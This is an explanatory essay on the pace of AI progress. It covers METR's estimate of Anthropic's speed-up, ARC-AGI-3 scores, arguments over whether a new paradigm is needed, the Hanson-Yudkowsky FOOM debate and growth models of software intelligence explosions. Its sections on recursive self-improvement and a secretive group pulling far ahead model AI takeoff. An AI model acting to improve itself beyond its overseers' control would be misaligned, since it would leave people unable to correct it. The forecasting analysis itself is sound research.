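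AI assistance with research is an unlikely cause of the 2024 speed-up. Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that the speed-up came at least 18 months before AI was much help to researchers, which he dates to models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. He suspects that the faster pace is temporary, because companies are scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. A company can cheaply increase reinforcement learning tenfold while it is 1% of the training budget, but not once it is half.

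### Anthropic's later speed-up

In November 2026, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR reported another change of pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

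METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research explains about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

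One method may instead have sped up OpenAI first and Anthropic later, as it spread between companies. Speed-ups at different times would be better explained by this than by AI assistance, which should have helped both companies at about the same time once it was good enough to speed up research.

METR's caveats are consistent with this. The speed-up looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies, which could mean that Anthropic was catching up, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance played a large role in late 2025, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

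The timing only partly fits, though. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its progress sped up. If reasoning was the method that spread, Anthropic must have needed those months to scale it up.

If Epoch AI is right about reasoning models, a single breakthrough can raise the pace of progress for years. The ECI frontier has kept rising at its faster rate since September 2024. This would weaken Rodriguez's argument in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a research breakthrough, a hiring spree or a large new dataset might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted.

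That steady rise is also some evidence against a large recent effect from AI assistance, which should have made the frontier speed up again. But the ECI tracks released models, and Anthropic's strongest models are internal. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace. The estimated speed-up rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included newer unreleased models. OpenAI's recent pre-training improvement may likewise be a second speed-up that public scores don't yet show clearly.

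Ord thinks Mythos also distorts METR's trend. It came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and allowing for this reduces the speed-up to about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR relied mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test the claim that Anthropic was merely catching up. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

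Faster progress on benchmarks may also overstate the change in real work. METR acknowledges that the index measures tasks that are easy to check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looked at data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. It found that the length of real research tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's time horizon had predicted.

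## Does further progress need a new breakthrough?

Current methods are still improving, so there is little direct evidence that AI needs another breakthrough to keep getting better. It is less clear whether those methods can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Some researchers expect more compute and steady refinement to be enough. Others think language models lack something essential to human learning and that AGI will need a different design.

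### What the Bitter Lesson claims

The argument that AI can keep progressing without a new breakthrough often starts with *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The essay reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

Chess researchers tried to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Search succeeded in Go about 20 years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then did better with even less built-in knowledge.

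Sutton's explanation is that researchers work as if the available compute were fixed, which makes adding human knowledge the obvious way to improve a system over a typical project. But compute keeps getting cheaper, and the added knowledge tends to complicate the system in ways that make extra compute harder to use.

"The Bitter Lesson" argues for general methods, which may or may not include today's language models. In Sutton's examples, progress came when researchers switched to a method that could use more compute, so his history includes breakthroughs as well as scaling. He names search and learning as the methods that seem to scale without limit, and the transformer is only one way to learn. He also wants AI that "can discover like we can" rather than AI that contains human discoveries. A language model gets most of its knowledge from human text, so a critic could use the essay to argue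 against language models.

Sutton's explanation also fits recent years less well than earlier decades. He credits the falling price of computation, but most of the recent growth in training compute has come from higher spending, which can't grow several-fold a year forever.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly from Google DeepMind, examines how AI might develop from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would outperform large organisations of people. It points out that brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, even when given more compute. Programs succeed because researchers find ways to search less, for example by training a network to estimate who is winning.

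### How ARC-AGI-3 fell

Language models now do well on several benchmarks that seemed to need new ideas. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI series consists of puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI. Scores on the original version stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models at 98.5%.

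ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced static puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan a route to it. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people, so a model that solves a game by trying everything scores poorly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that success would require "new AI capabilities", including exploration, memory and the ability to work out goals.

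ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores below 0.5% for both models. The table adds later scores from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, along with one that OpenAI quotes from the official test.

| Model | Date | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Soon after launch | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Soon after launch | 0.43% |
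| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. With the standard harness, a model has to choose what to write in its visible notes. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness, and 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

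TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% because the two scores came from different harnesses. Models have since scored between 97% and 100%, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness, so those scores can't safely be added to the table.

Even the standard scores may not be fully comparable between companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

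A lack of memory therefore accounted for part of the apparent gap in ability. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to the model. But memory can't explain the whole improvement, because Astra also did far better than Sol with the standard harness.

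The result also contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that AI would need more exploration than people even when it could finish a game. For comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

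The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that people underestimate what current methods can learn, but weaker evidence that those methods generalise to any new task. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls it plausible that the company trained on similar puzzles, although there is no evidence that it used the actual test. Opus 5 easily beat Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but did no better than it on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles.

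Some models also do well on the older puzzles and fail the new ones. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in capability but doesn't claim it is AGI. The games Astra played have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work. ARC Prize analysed how Astra played but not how OpenAI trained it, so an unpublished breakthrough may have contributed.

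### What language models may lack

One argument for a new paradigm is that AI learns far less from each experience than people do. An article in the AI publication Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, uses driving as an example. Its writer passed a driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Even at 60 miles an hour, 50 hours is only 3,000 miles, so Waymo's system has had more than 60,000 times as much practice on real roads alone.

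Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for decades that AI needs a different architecture. His proposed design, JEPA, predicts a compressed summary of what will happen instead of every word or pixel. He and his colleagues want to pair it with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. A robot using one version moved objects it hadn't seen before.

The usual comparison with people is somewhat unfair to AI, because evolution has already prepared people to learn. Newborns, for instance, prefer looking at shapes arranged like a face. ARC-AGI-3 also shows that a model that needs enormous amounts of training can still learn a new game in fewer moves than a person. It is much less clear whether that speed carries over to something as varied as driving.

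Another argument for needing a breakthrough is that developers normally freeze a language model's parameters before releasing it, so using the model doesn't change them. A person who spends six months in a job, by contrast, keeps what they learn.

Notes and stored reasoning can partly replace this kind of learning, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, but they have to fit in the model's limited working memory. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the missing ingredients that researchers are trying to add. They report a fairly broad consensus that current methods won't reach human-level AGI without such additions. They call these additions "evolutions" of the current paradigm because many researchers are already working on them with leading models, and reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as a completely new architecture or way of training.

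The third weakness, poor generalisation beyond the training data, is central to Byrnes's case against language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models' power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which gives them useful abilities quickly but limits them to roughly what people already know. He contrasts this with deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a grammatical sign language without having learned one. He argues that a language model trained on text without grammar wouldn't invent one.

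Recent mathematical results, if sound, are the best evidence that language models have already gone beyond repeating human knowledge. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-generated proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Many of those manuscripts include proofs that a computer can check.

However, mathematics is also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because its results are easy to check. Byrnes's own example of what AGI should be able to do is to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. People can attempt this with the brains they already have, but he expects that language models will never manage it, even with reinforcement learning and better tools.

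### Could a new paradigm arrive without a delay?

Even some people who have benefited from scaling expect more big ideas. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and thinks AI is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bet that there is an undiscovered architecture that is "as big of a gain" as transformers were over LSTMs.

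Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, quotes the remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. He treats it as a retreat from Altman's earlier claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But the headline overstates the remark, in which Altman bet that such an architecture exists but didn't say that progress would stop without it.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer had a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM at 2023 budgets. If effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, a gain of that size equals about 2.4 years of ordinary progress. The company that found it would make a very large jump, but others could eventually match it by continuing as before, unless the old architecture can't reach the same abilities at all.

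Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that needing a new paradigm wouldn't necessarily put AGI far in the future. It applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a wait which has already lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. A simple version puts the chance of waiting more than another t years, after a years have passed, at:

a / (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so this gives a 25% chance of an equally important idea within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an idea as important as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years and a 50% chance within about 16.

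The rule uses only the time since the last discovery, so these numbers are very rough. The essay's argument about compute is more persuasive. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and companies spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the data centres, so they could test a promising idea at large scale much sooner. According to the essay, they will probably do so when extra compute stops improving language models, and after a few months of confusion, progress could continue from the same point.

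Genewein and colleagues also expect paradigm shifts mainly when researchers reach the limits of current methods. They treat scaling, paradigm shifts, recursive improvement and groups of cooperating AI systems as four parallel routes to ASI. Progress on one route can speed up the others. For example, recursive improvement could produce a new paradigm, which could make further scaling more productive. Scaling is the only route with enough history for forecasters to fit a trend, but that doesn't make it more likely to lead to ASI.

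### Byrnes's brain-like paradigm

Byrnes expects a much less orderly change. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and he takes the human brain as proof that it exists. In his view, the cortex is a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and its design has to fit in a small genome. Nobody yet knows how this algorithm works, but it enabled humans to learn to farm, do science and build rockets.

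He therefore guesses that someone could train a human-level system from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with about a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. He expects ASI to arrive at most about two years after the new paradigm first looks relevant to AGI, with 0 to 30 person-years of research in between. The language-model scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for a similar gap.

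He reasons that a language model can produce useful work early by copying people, while a brain-like system would have to build up its own understanding instead. Most of the research would therefore come before the system could do anything impressive. He compares such a system with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and little more to go far beyond it.

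Byrnes uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort divided by the difficulty of improving. In most forecasts of an explosion, AI researchers make the effort rise very quickly. Byrnes instead assumes that the difficulty falls once someone finds the right algorithm, which would cause a sudden takeoff even without recursive self-improvement.

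*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the history of language models is weak evidence that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a method allows, in which case a new paradigm won't need years of refinement. However, its own breakdown of nanochat still leaves a fivefold gain from better learning algorithms after 2019, so the refinements weren't negligible.

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt says he expects weaker versions of the new paradigm to come first. Developers could combine them with language models, and progress might speed up without a sudden jump. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research.

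He also doubts that a simple core means quick development. He suggests that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet today's models took years to develop. Another commenter added that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many innovations that were each useful alone. Someone replied that engineers copying a finished steam engine might still have nothing that works until they add the last part.

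Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about imitation. Byrnes thinks it would hinder a brain-like system, because a person who automatically repeated everything they heard would understand less. Greenblatt thinks developers could find some way to use human data, which would make early versions more useful and the transition smoother.

How quickly a new kind of AI system could go from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one depends largely on how much compute its early versions need. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero took roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute to make this jump. If a new system needed a similar increase but reached a skilled human's level on one gaming graphics card, any large developer would already have enough compute. If it needed the largest available cluster to reach that level, the increase would take 2.4 to 4 years with compute growing 4.1-fold a year.

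If Greenblatt is right, there should therefore be a visible warning, because an expensive brain-like system would do useful work before it became superhuman. Byrnes predicts very little warning, so until a breakthrough happened, AI development would look much the same whether he was right or there was no simple core to find.

### Where the disagreement is about words

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a paradigm. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists chain of thought and test-time compute as a landmark discovery alongside the transformer. Genewein and colleagues include reinforcement learning and reasoning in the current paradigm. Byrnes separates reasoning from improvements in efficiency, while Epoch AI's researchers treated it as equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

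The same events can therefore support opposite conclusions. If reasoning was a new paradigm, its success shows that critics such as Marcus were right that scaling alone was not enough, but if it was another way to use more compute, scaling has kept working. Genewein and colleagues note that the later stages of training have begun to use as much compute as pre-training, or more, so "scaling" now often means scaling a kind of training that barely existed in 2023. If a company adds continual learning next, people will probably also disagree about whether that is a new paradigm.

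The two sides should still predict different results when a new model attempts an unfamiliar kind of task. Researchers could keep a set of interactive tasks private, including some that take weeks to learn, and give each new generation of models one attempt with full access to its own notes and reasoning. If current methods generalise well, scores should rise steadily as compute grows. If the critics are right, scores should stay low and improve mainly after developers start training on similar tasks.

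ARC-AGI-3 can't serve as this test, because its format is now public and its designers looked for tasks that were hard for AI. A fair version would use tasks that people can learn, chosen without first checking which ones current models fail.

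## Would self-improvement begin with one key insight or with many small gains?

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. Those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

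Good assumed more than his argument needs. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that an AI would only have to be very good at building AI, and could still be poor at other things, such as persuading people. Good's argument also leaves open how the process would start. The evidence so far favours a gradual start, with AI taking over a growing share of the work of improving AI. A single insight could still be decisive, but only under fairly demanding conditions.

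### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question on a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and some later exchanges. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", meaning that one system would far surpass everything else within weeks or hours. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, which he thought might double in size every one to twelve months, but he expected the gains to spread across many teams.

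Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for making better tools. It keeps its improvements secret and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had any chance of working.

He then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Six years later, Engelbart's team gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

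Hanson doubted that Engelbart had failed for lack of a few key insights. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Astral Codex Ten illustrates his view with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine and then the railway.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the human brain. Better tools and methods help people think, but they don't redesign the brain, which is much the same as it was when people invented farming. An AI that could rewrite itself would have no such fixed part, so each improvement could also improve the system that searches for the next one.

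Hanson objected that this theory was new and untested. He read it as implying that natural selection and human culture brought the biggest increases in growth, and that inventions such as sex and writing brought smaller ones. The fossil record didn't support this well, since the start of human culture is far less noticeable there than several earlier events. Farming and industry also seemed to have increased growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans had. He thought it implausible that writing had caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

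History can't really settle this part of the debate. If Yudkowsky is right that nothing in the past could redesign itself so thoroughly, past growth rates can neither rule out his prediction nor give it much support.

The two also disagreed about how many important ideas were missing. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky defined an insight as knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. He guessed that about ten insights separated AI from human-level intelligence, and that only one or two might be really important. Hanson thought powerful insights into architecture were rare, and that most of an AI's ability would come from accumulated knowledge and computing power.

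Whether one project could pull ahead also depended on how easily others could use its improvements. AI researchers in 2008 used many incompatible designs, so Yudkowsky expected each system's knowledge and improvements to be of little use to the others. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms and then converge on a few, which makes sharing much easier.

### The chain-reaction threshold

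Yudkowsky compared the start of self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of further splits caused by each split is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers.

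For AI, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If one improvement leads to k more in the next round, and each of those leads to another k, the total is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

When k is below 1, the total number of improvements approaches 1 / (1 − k). The process stops after about ten improvements if k is 0.9, but never stops if k is 1.1.

| Rounds | Total at k = 0.9 | Total at k = 1 | Total at k = 1.1 |
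|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100 | about 138,000 |

An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, has a low k. Running it on its own code may make it faster, but the faster version is no better at finding further improvements.

The comparison with a reactor is only rough. Atoms split in much the same way each time, but an AI can't make the same improvement twice, so Yudkowsky treats k as an average over many improvements. The comparison also leaves out how much each improvement adds. If each one added much less than the last, an endless series could still produce only a modest total gain.

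The speed of the process depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006 only with the help of a few neutrons that came out after a delay, so its intensity took two minutes to double. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

AI research has delays of its own. A change to some code might help immediately, but a new model needs a training run and new chips need a factory. At k = 1.1, the number of improvements per round doubles about every seven rounds. Doubling would take about a week if each round took a day, but nearly two years if each took three months.

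Improvements may quickly become harder to find, which would keep k low. Yudkowsky considers a case in which w units of work produce an improvement of only log(w). Using natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work would produce an improvement of 6.908, and reinvesting that would raise it only to 6.915. He doubts that returns are this poor, because evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. But he calls his summary of that evidence "incredibly oversimplified".

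In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement would probably either die out quickly or explode, because a moderate pace would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A commenter called this a false dichotomy, because if capability y grows at a rate of m × y, it grows exponentially for any positive m, and m could be moderate. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky explained that most possible speeds would look either stalled or explosive, because people see only a narrow range of speeds as moderate. This argument is reasonable if nobody knows anything about m, but the pace of AI research so far provides some information about it.

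Passing a threshold also doesn't require a key insight. The 57th layer of Fermi's pile was much like the 56 before it, and an ordinary improvement could likewise push k above 1 if enough others had come first.

More hardware could do the same. "Hard Takeoff" imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need 50 years to make the changes it already has in mind. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, the 50 years would shrink to five. Later improvements would also run on the larger system, which would make them more likely to lead to others.

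Yudkowsky expected a jump once AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. He thought the AI could then improve all of the processes that had produced it.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano expects k for the combined process of people and AI improving AI to pass 1 well before anything dramatic happens, so he doesn't think k = 1 is the important threshold. Takeoff would then speed up a process that was already growing, and forecasters could estimate the pace of takeoff from the progress human researchers make.

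Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to cover everything from people doing almost all of the research to AI doing most of it.

The combined process might not change suddenly. Suppose, for example, that each improvement leads to 1.1 more, 1.0 from people and 0.1 from AI. As AI improves, its contribution gradually rises, and once it passes 1, AI could keep the process going by itself. But the combined k would only rise from just under 2 to just over 2 at that point, so the pace of progress would barely change.

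The point at which AI can continue improving itself without people could still matter a great deal. If people are the slow part of each round of improvement, AI working alone might complete many more rounds in the same time. An earlier stage might also give little warning. Yudkowsky has pointed out that a nearly critical nuclear pile preceded the critical one by only about an hour.

Christiano's view depends partly on AI becoming good at AI research at about the same time as it becomes good at other work. Yudkowsky had suggested that AI could become unusually good at programming, because people have no natural sense for code and have to work through it piece by piece. Christiano replied in 2022 that coding systems learned to program with much the same styles and tools that people use, and seemed likely to reach human level in programming at roughly the same time as in other areas.

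He also expected individual innovations to be fairly modest, reducing the compute needed for an impressive result by a factor of 2, or maybe 10, but not 100. The estimated tenfold gain from reasoning models fits this prediction. The transformer's estimated 352-fold advantage at 2023 compute budgets doesn't fit, but that figure partly reflects years of growth in compute, not just the original idea.

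Another participant thought AI might find a 100-fold gain by combining expert knowledge of neuroscience, chips and learning theory. Christiano answered that AI would make such discoveries slightly faster than people before it made them much faster. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI accepted that self-improvement might not be the first important threshold, but still expected other thresholds. He thought an AI that could do one science would probably have the machinery to do them all.

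If METR's best guess about Anthropic is correct, it supports Christiano's account. It would mean that AI is already speeding up progress at a company where people still do much of the research, without causing anything like a FOOM.

### How the predictions turned out

Several of the predictions in the 2008 debate and its sequels are now possible to judge.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far |
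|---|---|---|---|
| Was a hand-built database of facts a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI arrive before computer simulations of human brains? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky |
| Would methods spread easily between AI systems? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Would progress depend heavily on compute? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge people had built up? | Much less than people do | Yes | Mixed |

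The database was Cyc, a project to enter facts about the world by hand and have a computer reason about them. Hanson admired it, while Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing about the real world. Language models have since far surpassed Cyc without using its database.

Yudkowsky's most serious error was about compute. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. Hanson said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough for people to use old methods "more vigorously". Hanson's description fits AlexNet quite well, since its developers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than would otherwise have been practical.

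Yudkowsky estimated the compute needed to run a mind, which is far less than the compute needed to train one. Small language models now run on laptops, but they are much weaker than the best models and don't keep learning from experience.

The transformer paper probably wouldn't have had much effect in 2008 without modern chips, because the transformer's advantage was only about sixfold in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparisons. This weakens another argument he could make, that researchers then would have learned more from the paper than from a shipment of the chips.

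Yudkowsky later said that AI relied on compute because of the limits of human researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, since much more efficient methods could exist. But his explanation would fit almost any amount of compute researchers ended up using.

Hanson was right that methods would spread. Most leading systems now use neural networks, and an improvement to the transformer can help with text, images and speech. Learned knowledge is harder to transfer between models. Developers can connect an image model to a language model, or average the parameters of models that share their early training. But they still train most large models from scratch, and they can't simply combine the knowledge of two models trained separately.

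Yudkowsky's best evidence that AI may not need much human knowledge is AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at Go without studying any human games. Hanson replied that Go is a narrow task and that he had always expected narrow tools to improve quickly without much accumulated knowledge. Language models, which are far more general, learned mostly from human writing. That favours Hanson unless the systems that eventually matter most learn more like AlphaGo Zero.

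Hanson did slightly better overall, mainly because compute has been so important. But Yudkowsky later wrote that events had turned out even further from Hanson's view than he had argued they would, because surprisingly simple architectures had produced systems that generalise and improve quickly with more compute.

During the debate, he predicted that an AI able to do research as well as people could also learn many other jobs. It is less clear whether he predicted that a simple architecture would be enough.

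This success also weakened one of Yudkowsky's own arguments. He said he could now imagine AI reaching human level, or somewhat beyond, without the self-improvement he had thought necessary, so he found it more plausible that AI could stay at such levels for a while before a FOOM started.

Language models don't completely fit either side's account. A simple, general architecture, the transformer, made an enormous difference, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on insight. But Google researchers published it, so competitors could build on it, and turning the idea into today's systems took large investments, shared methods and a lot of small engineering work. Altman said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things, though it also used about 100 times as much training compute.

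### What would make one insight decisive

A single insight could start a FOOM if it gave a large gain with existing compute, was quick to implement and stayed within one group. Yudkowsky's most extreme version of a local takeoff includes similar conditions. In it, there are few leading projects, they publish little, and one of them pushes k above 1 with an algorithmic improvement that no one else has.

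The size of the gain determines how far ahead the group starts. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, a 100-fold gain equals about 22 months of ordinary progress. A gain that appeared only at much larger compute budgets would be less decisive, because the group would first have to get more chips, giving competitors time to notice and catch up.

The time needed to use each improvement may matter even more. Suppose a group keeps its insight secret for eight months and has a k of 1.1. If each round takes two months, the group completes four rounds, and the number of improvements per round rises by 46%. If each round takes a week, it completes about 35, and the number rises 28-fold.

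In an extreme case that even Yudkowsky finds implausible, a simple trick would produce superintelligence five seconds after someone found it. Competitors would be unlikely to find the same trick in that time, so secrecy would hardly matter.

Secrecy matters much more when the process takes months. In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed conditions that help a winner pull far ahead, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and conditions that keep competitors close, such as shared standards and information leaks. The transformer was a crucial choice, but its inventors published it. Reasoning models also spread quickly, with Anthropic releasing one five months after OpenAI's first. Leading companies now publish less about their methods, so a future insight might take longer to spread.

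For language models, quick implementation may be the hardest condition to meet, because companies often need large training runs to find out whether an idea works. But if the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects really needed only one gaming graphics card, a small group could test and improve it quickly without attracting attention. Anyone else who learned the idea could do the same, so the group would keep its advantage only as long as it kept the idea secret or improved it faster than others.

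## Can AI research done by AI continue without more compute?

AI systems could keep improving AI on a fixed stock of hardware, but nobody knows whether progress would speed up or gradually slow down. The central estimates are close to the threshold between the two, and their error ranges extend far to both sides.

The k in the previous section, the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible, is hard to observe. Economists use a related model based on growth rates, which researchers can measure at least roughly.

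### The growth model

The model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain innovation in general. Let A be software efficiency and R the research effort that goes into improving it:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since two teams may try the same idea. The exponent β is positive and makes ideas harder to find as A rises. For example, researchers can correct Kaplan's rule only once, and then have to look for something else.

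If people do all the research and their number stays fixed, growth slows down as A rises. Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how this changes when AI does the research. The amount of AI labour is then the available compute multiplied by A, because more efficient software lets the same chips do more research. With compute fixed, R rises in proportion to A:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

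Growth accelerates if r = λ/β is larger than 1. When λ is 1, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) applied this test to AI and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. With λ = 1, an r of 1.5 means β is 0.67 and each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last. An r of 0.7 means β is 1.43 and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long.

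| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 13 months |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. So even at an r of 0.7, AI would keep improving for a long time without new chips, but more and more slowly.

### Estimating r

Suppose that software efficiency and research effort have both been growing at steady rates, g_A and g_R. For growth in A to stay steady, the extra effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty, so λ × g_R = β × g_A. Rearranging gives:

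r = g_A / g_R

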